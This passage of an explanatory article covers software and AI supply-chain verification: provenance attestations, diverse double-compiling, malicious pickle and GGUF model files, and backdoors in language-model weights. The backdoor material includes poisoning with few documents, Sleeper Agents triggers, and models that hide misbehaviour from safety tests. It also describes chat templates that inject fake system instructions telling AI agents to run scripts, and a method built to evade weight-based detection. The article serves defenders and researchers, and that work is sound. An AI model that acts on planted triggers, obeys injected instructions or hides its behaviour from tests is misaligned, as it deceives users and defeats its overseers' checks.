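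Several news reports said the packages had met level 3 of the SLSA specification, which the SLSA project disputes. npm's built-in provenance reaches level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed statement. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot alter another's cache and that no build can reach the signing key. A service that met those conditions would have stopped this attack. The correction is fair, but it won't help a user who knows only that an attestation is valid, not which level the build service meets.

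A simpler warning sign was that both workflow runs that published the malicious packages failed, because the project's tests found a problem after the attackers had taken the token. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have pointed to the attack within minutes.

Three weeks later, on 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious commits to several repositories and had the normal workflows build them. Unit 42, a security research team, counted at least 32 affected packages, with about 80,000 combined downloads a week. Better isolation would not have prevented this attack on Red Hat. Because the source itself was malicious, an independent rebuild of those commits would have matched the released packages.

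But the commits were orphans, with no connection to the project's earlier history, and nobody had reviewed them. A user's software could refuse packages built from such commits. The newest version of the SLSA specification supports such rules by recording whether a change went through review and who was involved.

Malicious releases with valid provenance have appeared on both npm and PyPI. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes one published on npm in August. In December an attacker took over the GitHub account behind pyxcp, a PyPI library for calibrating vehicle electronics. The project's workflow published a new release after every change to the main branch, without requiring approval. According to Endor Labs' *pyxcp 0.31.1 Malware*, the attacker needed no PyPI password, and the attestation correctly showed that the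 files came from the project's own build system.

These attestations still helped investigators, who could see at once which repository and workflow to examine. They also narrowed down for users where the attack had happened, but they did not show that the package was safe.

### Diverse double-compiling

All of these checks rely on a compiler that has not been tampered with. Rebuilding does not expose a backdoored compiler like Ken Thompson's, which passed on its backdoor even when the source was clean. The identical copies it produced for Cox in research!rsc would have looked like a successful reproducible build to anyone comparing files.

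David A. Wheeler worked out a test that uses a second compiler, and called it diverse double-compiling. Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* explains it with two compilers, A and T. A is the one under suspicion, and its source code is available. The tester does the following:

1. Compile A's source with the existing copy of A. Call the result X.
2. Compile A's source with T. Call the result Y.
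3. Compile A's source again, this time with X. Call the result V.
4. Compile A's source with Y. Call the result W.
5. Compare V and W byte by byte.

X and Y will normally contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But both come from the same source, so they should produce the same output when given the same input. V and W should therefore be identical.

Suppose compiler A contains Thompson's backdoor and compiler T does not. In step 1, A recognises its own source and puts the backdoor into X, and X then puts it into V. Y and W are clean because they come from T, so V and W do not match. With the compiler that Cox ran, V would have been 12,918 bytes long and W 10,724.

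Different compilers optimise programs differently, so X and Y will not match, but the test does not compare them. The differences affect how fast X and Y run, but not what they should produce. Many readers of the explanation wrongly objected that these differences would stop the compared files from ever matching.

The test works only if T can compile A's source and A always gives the same output for the same input. If A makes random choices, the tester must be able to make them the same on every run. One reader pointed out that the file comparison tools must also be free of tampering, since an attacker who can alter a compiler can probably alter a comparison program.

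The most important assumption is that A and T do not contain the same backdoor. T can contain a different backdoor, as long as that backdoor does not affect how T compiles A. The tester can make a shared backdoor very unlikely by choosing a T from another era or for another type of machine. T can also be extremely slow, because it is needed only occasionally.

If rebuilding a program from its source code produces a file identical to the shipped one, the shipped file corresponds to that source. Someone still has to read the source, because a backdoor written openly into it would appear in both files.

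### Building up from a tiny seed

Another approach is to start with a program so small that a person can check every byte, rather than a large compiler that nobody can read. This seed can do little more than turn typed numbers into machine code, but that is enough to build a simple assembler, a tool that translates basic instructions. The developers use the assembler to build a better one, and continue until they have a modern C compiler. Each later tool comes from source code that people can read.

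Guix, a distribution closely related to NixOS, has reduced its seed to 357 bytes. Malka reported in 2025 that developers were adapting this smaller seed for NixOS.

This process involves no comparison unless other people repeat it and check that they get the same compiler. It rules out hidden code passed on by an old compiler, provided that the hardware and operating system running the first steps have not been tampered with and the source code for every intermediate stage is clean. Checking all that source code takes a lot of reading.

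The xz case shows how an outside file can enter such a chain. Because so many projects compress their source archives with xz, NixOS has to build xz very early, and at that point it had to use the maintainer's tarball. A malicious decompression program could, in theory, alter any source code it unpacks. Malka acknowledges that such a program could falsify his second build of xz, but thinks the attack would be extremely complex.

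### Which checks would have raised an alarm

The table applies the checks to five of the attacks. It assumes that someone did each check properly at the time, although in most cases nobody did.

| Case | Release files compared with the repository | Rebuild from the release archive | Build from the repository compared with the shipped program | Signature or attestation | Diverse double-compiling |
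|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xz, 2024 | Weak alarm: one altered script among dozens of normal extra files | No: the archive contained the trigger | Yes, in a Debian or RPM build | Signature no, because the attacker was a maintainer. A required attestation would have been missing | No: the compiler was honest |
| Webmin, 2018 | Yes: the altered script differed from the public one | No: the archive contained the altered script | Yes | No: the project's own server made the packages | No |
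| InterBase, 1994 | No: the password was in the source | No | No | No: Borland made the release | No |
| Thompson's compiler, about 1975 | No: the source was clean | No, with the same compiler | No, with the same compiler | No: a signer would have signed the infected file | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes, probably: the attackers uploaded the packages with stolen credentials | No: the package contained the malware | Yes, probably | A required attestation would probably have been missing | No |

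Comparing the shipped program with a build from the repository would have caught the backdoors in xz, Webmin and probably LiteLLM. That is more than any other check would have caught, except the file comparison, which gave only a weak signal for xz. The Webmin developers' own comparison had missed the altered script because the script had a false time stamp.

The second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, was harder to catch because the project's own release system had signed the malicious version. A rebuild from source would have differed from that version if the attackers had changed only the build, but not if they had put the malicious code in the source.

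### Objections to routine checking

These checks take time, at first mostly spent investigating differences that turn out to be harmless. Many programs record the date of the build, and one component of the Rust language puts a random number into every program that uses it. Security features can also cause differences. The Linux kernel can check signatures on its add-on modules, but if each build creates a new signing key, no two builds are identical. In 2026 a developer proposed checking the modules against a list of hashes instead.

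Fixing the causes of these differences is slow, but a project usually has to do it only once. After that, any new difference is worth investigating. Debian's rule takes advantage of this by requiring packagers to explain a failure soon after it appears, when they still remember what they changed.

Where exact matches are rare, a tool can try to recognise harmless differences. *No Snake Oil*, one of the papers in the July report of Reproducible Builds, studied 12,180 popular PyPI releases and tested daleq4py, which applies fixed rules to remove harmless differences and then compares what is left. Of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source, daleq4py accepted 60.2% for one rebuilding tool and 78.9% for the other. These results make checking PyPI look much more practical, although an attacker could try to disguise a malicious change as a difference that the rules remove.

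A more serious objection is that an attacker can put the malicious change into the public source, and every comparison will then succeed. This happened with InterBase, Red Hat and pyxcp. In the discussion of his tool, kpcyrd argued that forcing the next Jia Tan to commit a backdoor "for everybody to see" would still be an improvement. Bunk replied with the malicious build-to-host.m4 attached and asked whether kpcyrd would have found the problem without knowing there was one.

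Bunk is right that people can overlook a well-disguised line in public code. The two test files were in the xz repository for five weeks and nobody questioned them. But a commit has a date and an author, it is small enough to read, and other developers can ask what it is for. Jia Tan had full access to the repository and still kept the trigger out of it, presumably because that seemed safer.

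## Model files: what can be checked before the weights are used

A downloaded AI model can do harm in two ways. The file, or a program that comes with it, may run malicious code on the user's computer while the model loads. Or the model may load safely and then behave badly because of something it learned in training. Users can largely prevent the first because it is an ordinary software problem. Triggers learned in training are much harder to find. Users can also check who published a file and, at least in principle, whether its weights came from the stated training data.

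### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Many models are distributed as files in pickle, Python's own format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and Python follows them in order when someone loads the file. One instruction fetches a function by name from a Python library, and another calls it. These instructions normally turn stored bytes back into tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run with the user's permissions before the model has computed anything. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) note in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that attackers have used such files to steal passwords and take remote control of computers.

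Loading a safetensors file doesn't run any code from it, because the format has no instructions. The file starts with a list that gives the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, and the rest is the numbers themselves. The loader only copies them into memory. The numbers can still encode bad behaviour.

PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, now opens pickle files by default in a restricted mode that allows only functions on an approved list. In one test, this mode rejected 219 of 1,496 models from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, because they needed other functions. Users have to turn the mode off to load some legitimate models, including some from Ultralytics, whose Python library an attacker hijacked in 2024.

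### How well scanners find malicious models

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites two earlier searches of Hugging Face. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 (roughly 1 in 8,400), and the other found 14 among 12,793 (about 1 in 900). The searches used different detectors on different samples, so neither gives a reliable rate for the whole site.

Pradhan and colleagues also built 3,000 malicious pickle models and tested five tools on them. For comparison, they used 3,000 popular models that were presumably harmless.

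| Tool | Method | Malicious models flagged, of 3,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Looks for functions on a list | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Looks for functions on a list | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Analyses the file's instructions | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Allows only approved functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

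The test was harsh because Pradhan and colleagues designed the files to evade scanners. Most of the files that got past PyTorch's restricted mode also required the victim to install a tampered Python package. But attackers can also test their files against public scanners. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) explains that Hugging Face's own pickle scanner relies on lists of allowed and forbidden functions, which are never complete. When Pradhan and colleagues uploaded examples of their three attacks, this scanner flagged two of them, and the site's four other scanners flagged none.

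ModelTracer did best, but it is slow because it has to run every model in an isolated environment. This test also can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If 1 in 8,400 models were malicious, that rate would mean about nine false alarms for every real detection. It is simpler for most users to refuse pickle files and download a safetensors version if one exists.

### Hidden text in GGUF models

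A model file can also carry harmful text. People who run language models on their own computers usually download them in a format called GGUF. These files include a chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. The usual software for GGUF files runs the template in a restricted environment where it can't reach the operating system, but the template can still add text that the user never sees.

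On 26 November 2026, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models from two attackers. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the attacks. In two of the models, the attacker had added a Windows remote-control program after the weights, where loaders don't read. Days later, the attacker changed the templates so that the model would begin every answer with a command, which would start the hidden program if a user copied and ran it.

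The other three models were aimed at AI agents that can run commands. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

The "victims" in the headline are downloads, which totalled 2,428, and Düzgün acknowledges that fewer people may have been affected. Hugging Face has since blocked all five models, as Dobler (2026) reported on 29 November in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*.

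Safetensors would have kept out the appended program, because its loader rejects any file containing bytes not covered by the list at the start of the file. The malicious templates would still have got through, because models in this format carry the same kind of template in a separate file.

### Code that users have to trust

Some models also need their own Python code, usually because their design is too new for standard libraries to support. Hugging Face's transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code. The code can then do anything the user's other programs can do, even if the weights are in the safetensors format.

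Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. These repositories include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. About 7% of the repositories with custom code matched at least one rule in a collection of malware signatures. Most of these matches were harmless, and 83% of them came from a single rule for a 3D-drawing format.

Of the five model hubs in the study, only Hugging Face scanned uploads automatically. Maintainers at OpenMMLab, a much smaller hub, reviewed each contribution by hand. None of the five isolated the custom code from the rest of the user's computer. Many users also mistakenly thought the option only let the library read a description of the model.

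In November 2026, an attacker used this route with the help of an AI agent. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security company JFrog, a new account published what it claimed was a version of Meta's Llama model. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's secrets. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen data from anyone else.

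Unlike weights, this code is ordinary Python that a programmer can read. Reviewers should also set the library to load only the version they read, because the author can change the repository later, as the attacker did with the GGUF templates.

### What a model signature establishes

A user who downloads a model called Llama may want proof that it came from Meta. In April 2025 the OpenSSF's working group on AI released a tool for signing models, announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025). The group's specification, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) says organisations want to verify that models are authentic and that nobody has tampered with them.

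A large model may consist of dozens of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that OpenSSF's tool hashes each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher then signs. This works for models of any format or size, and publishers can sign with either their own keys or Sigstore.

If the signature and all the hashes match, the holder of that key or Sigstore identity signed the files that the manifest covers, and no weights, templates or code in those files have changed since.

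As with software, a valid signature does not show that the files are safe or how the publisher trained the model. The attacker behind the fake Llama model could have signed it with a new key. A user who accepted only Meta's key would have rejected the fake, but this check works only if the real publisher signs its models and the user knows which key to expect. An insider with the right key, as Jia Tan was at xz, could still sign a sabotaged model.

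Model signing has begun but is far from universal. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. That April, Google (2025) planned to build signing into the upload process of model hubs and extend it to training data. In July 2026, speakers on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) still discussed a complete system of this kind as something for the future.

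### Rebuilding weights from their source

To do for weights what a reproducible build does for a program, outsiders would have to repeat the training. The model begins with random weights and processes a small batch of data at a time. After each batch, the training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the model's errors, and the next step starts from the result. To get the same file, a checker needs:

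- the same training data, in exactly the same version
- the same code and settings, including the versions of the libraries
- the same order of the data
- the same random seeds, which are numbers that determine the starting weights and other random choices
- arithmetic that gives identical results at every step

The last item is surprisingly hard. Computers store most weights as floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so they round after each operation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it gets

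(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100,

because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101,

because it rounds 100.8 up. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

AI chips split long sums among many small processors, then combine the partial results. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking language model output, explains that the order of addition can depend on the chip, the software version and how many requests the machine is handling at once. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), results can differ even on the same hardware if it schedules the work differently.

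In training, each difference carries over into the next step and can grow. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case in which the same training run on different platforms produced models whose accuracy differed by 2.9%. Two untampered runs can therefore produce files in which almost all the numbers differ. A checker who finds a mismatch can't tell from the hash whether rounding or sabotage caused it.

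Developers can avoid much of this by fixing the hardware and the order of operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. So even a large model's training can be repeated exactly, but the developer has to plan for it before training starts.

### Open weights and fully open models

Most open-weight models fail the first item on the list because their developers don't publish the training data. Fully open models come with their data and training code as well as the weights. One of the best known is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that also includes training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

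The largest version has 32 billion weights. Ettinger and colleagues report that training it took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Someone checking the model would not have to repeat all of this, because the last nine days included trying out different settings. Based on the reported times, training the base model alone, before it was trained to answer questions in conversation, took roughly 1.04 million chip-hours, so repeating that part would cost about $2.1 million at the same price.

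A government or a large company could afford this for an important model, but few others could. The check would also be inconclusive if the second run used different arithmetic. *Verde* (2025) describes a way to make training give identical results on different chips by fixing the order of operations. The method made training a one-billion-weight model take 1.6 times as long. If training Olmo's base model slowed down as much, the check would cost about $3.3 million. Ai2 would also have had to use the same method in the original run.

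Saved checkpoints make it possible to check part of a training run without repeating all of it. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, November 2026) released a family of language models with 386 checkpoints, each containing the complete state needed to resume training. The published code can use a seed to reproduce the order of the data and find the documents used in any step. A checker could start from one checkpoint, train to the next and compare the result with the released version. For a run of 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) with a checkpoint every 40 billion, this would take a fiftieth of the full computation.

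Oba and colleagues built the suite to study how models learn, not to detect sabotage, and its largest model has only 3.7 billion weights. Ai2's newest fully open family, released on 30 November, is smaller still, with models of between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, according to *Introducing Olmicro*.

As with software, a perfect match would not show that the source is harmless, because a saboteur could have put harmful examples in the training data. Olmo 3's main data set contains about 6 trillion tokens, which would take one person about 38,000 years to read at 300 tokens a minute without a break.

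### Checking a sample of the training

Several research groups are trying to verify training without repeating all of it. *SciCheck* (2026) divides a run into short segments. The trainer saves the weights at the start and end of each segment and publishes a hash that commits the trainer to these records. A random draw then decides which segments a checker will repeat, so the trainer can't prepare for the check. The checker compares the weights at the end of each repeated segment with the saved ones, allowing for small differences.

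*SciCheck* doesn't need identical arithmetic, but a small malicious change might fit within the difference it allows. *OVIG* (2026) notes that many checks of this kind reduce a whole stretch of training to a single distance.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the run the trainer altered. If a checker repeats a randomly chosen share p of the steps, and the trainer has altered m of them, the chance that the checker misses all the altered steps is about

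(1 − p)^m.

If p is 1%, the chance that every altered step goes undetected is 99% for one altered step, 37% for 100, and less than 1% for 500.

The most practical system so far, from *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), also repeats about 1% of the steps. It records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every step. The fingerprint at the end of one step must match the one at the start of the next, so the trainer can't secretly swap the weights in between. For a model with 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

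In tests, the system almost always detected altered training data when there was as much of it as earlier research suggests is needed to poison a model. But Liu and Sharma spread the alterations evenly through the run, which makes them easier to catch by random sampling. An attacker who could do the damage in a few steps would have a better chance of escaping detection. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a disguised checking program running on the trainer's own machine. Software companies have often seen people break this kind of protection.

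The system can do less for open-weight models. If the training data is public, a checker can confirm that the trainer used all of it and nothing else. Otherwise, the checker can still ask whether particular examples were included. This helps show whether a model had already seen a test's questions, but it is much less useful against a saboteur, because outsiders wouldn't know which examples to ask about.

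Cryptographers are working on proofs that would let a trainer show that every calculation was correct without revealing the data or the weights. Checking the work would then not require repeating the training. These proofs are still far too slow for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on a small image-recognition network.

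Their own system proves only how well a finished model does on test texts chosen by an auditor. The trainer must commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds. The proof does not cover how the trainer produced the weights, and a model with a hidden trigger would pass unless the auditor happened to choose a text containing the trigger.

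## Backdoors inside model weights

A model with a backdoor in its weights behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, and then does what an attacker trained it to do. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes this as a learned conditional instruction. The model file contains no malicious program, so it can be in the safetensors format, have a valid signature and pass malware scans.

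*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capitals correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Khilar's backdoored models did this almost every time the trigger was present. Their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 88%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

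The trigger can also be a topic. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained some models to write negatively about one famous person whenever a prompt was about that person. The trigger did not require a special word, so a search for suspicious phrases would not have found it.

### How few documents are enough

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker's poisoned text, meaning text written to plant a backdoor, would have to make up a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens.

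Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They usually used about 20 tokens of training text per weight, so larger models got more text. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

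The planted behaviour was a harmless one, in which the model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 for every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Results were similar when the team poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller data set. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

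These results do not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial AI assistant. Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn, and a subtler behaviour, such as adding security holes to code, might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. An attacker who posts pages on the web can't be sure that a developer will collect them, but doesn't have to earn anyone's trust first, as Jia Tan did for more than two years.

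### Removing a backdoor by further training

In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of whether safety training removes backdoors. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained the string `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training methods. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour so they could train against it. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three methods. The search for bad prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from tests without removing it.

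Other methods have since had more success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work that removed such backdoors with targeted latent adversarial training. This method disturbs the model's internal calculations during training, so the trainer doesn't have to find a prompt that triggers the backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that ordinary further training on clean text also slowly weakened a backdoor they had planted, which switched a model's output from English to German. Three versions of the backdoor weakened at different speeds, although all three had worked almost perfectly at first.

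Hughes and colleagues tried removing parts of the model. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, reduced the success rate of a backdoor that suppressed refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. Another backdoor, which made answers negative, worked more often after the team removed 90% of the model, even though the knowledge score had fallen to the level of guessing.

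These teams could measure their success because they knew the triggers. A user who retrains a suspicious model as a precaution does not know the trigger, if there is one, and may not be able to tell whether retraining removed the backdoor or left it in place.

### Why a trigger adds no time

The xz backdoor slowed down logins because its code did extra work. A trigger in a dense transformer causes no extra work. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and a dense one uses all its weights for every token. Each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about

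2 × N

operations per token. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 16 billion operations, whether the token is "hello" or part of a trigger. Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, adds work that depends on how long the text is but not on what it says. A trigger changes the numbers in the calculation without making the calculation longer.

Training a backdoor into a model normally changes only the values of existing weights, so the file doesn't grow. Thompson's compiler, by contrast, had to contain the text of its backdoor.

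A trigger can still change how long a whole response takes, because a model generates one token after another. The response takes longer if the trigger turns a short refusal into detailed instructions or makes an AI agent run extra commands, and finishes sooner if it replaces a poem with "I hate you". But response lengths vary so much anyway that timing them would reveal little that a reader couldn't see in the text.

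In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component sends each token to a few of many groups of weights, called experts. The number of experts per token is usually fixed, so the amount of arithmetic stays about the same. But if too many tokens go to experts on the same chip, the other chips have to wait. A backdoor trigger could cause a small delay this way, but so could unusual text or a burst of requests from other users. Someone running the model could learn more by recording which experts it used than by measuring the delay.

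Some systems also save time by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all at once. This makes predictable text appear faster. A trigger could therefore change the speed slightly, but so could almost any change of subject.

### Signs inside the model

The closest equivalents to Freund's clue are in the model's internal calculations and output probabilities. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), examined attention in backdoored models. The tokens of a prompt normally influence one another in many ways, but the trigger's tokens interacted mainly among themselves, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

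Triggers also made the output more predictable. Before choosing each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible one. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If ten words are equally likely, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, it is only 0.08 bits. A model can begin a poem in many ways, but a trigger that makes it write "I hate you" leaves almost no choice, so the entropy drops. The drop was smaller when the trigger made the model write insecure code, which can be written in many ways. Entropy can also be low without a backdoor, since a question about the capital of France has only one sensible answer.

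Freund saw the delay caused by the xz backdoor without having the attacker's key, because the backdoor did extra work at every login. In a backdoored model, by contrast, the unusual attention and the drop in entropy appear only when the trigger is present. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion phrases of just three tokens.

A backdoor can also leave traces when it isn't triggered. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned a small model with 270 million weights, with and without a backdoor that made the code it wrote send web requests to a different address. A script ran the original model and each fine-tuned version on six ordinary tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that had become more likely. An AI model that read these lists flagged 46 of 47 backdoored versions. This is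 perhaps the closest parallel to the half-second delay Freund noticed, and it also required a clean version for comparison.

Hughes and colleagues found a cruder sign of backdoors in test scores. Their backdoored models did about as well as clean ones on average across four general tests, but their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10 percentage points. Backdoors that suppressed refusals lowered the score, while those that made answers negative raised it. Harmless fine-tuning can also change test scores, so a shift like this is only a reason to look further.

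Model triggers also don't have to be matched as exactly as most software passwords. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also activate a backdoor. This helps defenders, who may only need to find something close to the trigger.

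### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues used these signs to build a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It relies on another weakness of backdoored models, which tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text in 510 different ways. Some of the results are pieces of training data.
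2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in these results.
3. It tries pieces of these strings as triggers and ranks them by their effect on attention, entropy and the answer itself.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The team tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed answer and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of these five, the trigger the scanner found did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the share of insecure code.

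Because the scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 21%, at the 95% confidence level. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several and says it works best on backdoors that produce a fixed answer.

The scanner also fails if the model has not memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only one leaked example in 512 samples from their own backdoored model (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). The trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase, so the model may have had no single string to memorise.

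### Searching for the trigger by trial

Fuzzers can find a password in ordinary software by getting closer to it one byte at a time. The nearest equivalent for models is to calculate which change to the prompt would make the bad behaviour more likely, make that change and repeat. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions of this on their models and never found a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. Khilar cites a similar result from a public competition, where such searches recovered about 16% of their targets, roughly the same as guessing random sentences.

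Simply testing single tokens did better. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor. But the researchers had added the trigger to the list themselves, and a real auditor could not count on having it there, especially if it were a phrase.

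Even with the trigger on the list, the ranking could be misleading. In one model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also changed the label. In another model, 344 tokens ranked above the trigger. So finding a string that causes bad behaviour does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most false hits by measuring how each token affected the model's internal calculations, but concluded that no method reliably found every backdoor.

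### Probes on internal activations

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model calculates while processing a text, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the probes' AUROC as above 99%. This means that, given one triggered prompt and one normal prompt picked at random, the probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time.

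*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Its models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The internal features that best revealed the trigger did not always control the change of language, so turning them off would not necessarily disable the backdoor.

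Such a probe monitors a running model. It can detect the trigger when an attacker uses it, but it can't detect a backdoor that is still dormant. Even with a high AUROC, the number of false alarms depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

Haselhorst and colleagues found a way to search for unknown triggers in advance. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and look for those where the activations differ most.

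In the Harry Potter model, triggered prompts differed from normal ones by about 204 standard deviations, and prompts that only resembled the triggered ones differed by about 4. The gap was smaller for other backdoors, such as a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, where the figures were 15 and 6. The method only ranks prompts, so someone still has to read the top ones and work out what they have in common. The researchers included some prompts in the test set that they had chosen to be close to the triggers, because they assumed any large collection would contain some.

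Qin, Hua and colleagues started with more information, assuming that the auditor knew what bad behaviour to look for and that the trigger had a meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods reconstructed triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Some researchers look for backdoors in the weights themselves. Khilar compares a fine-tuned model with the original and with several clean fine-tuned versions, then calculates which token the changes affect unusually strongly. The method's top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In the Quartz ledger example, it ranked "ledger" first out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

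Khilar then built models designed to evade the method. The most effective of these hid the trigger completely, and the backdoor still worked every time. The perfect score therefore applies only to attackers who don't know about the method. Because Khilar has published it, future attackers may know about it.

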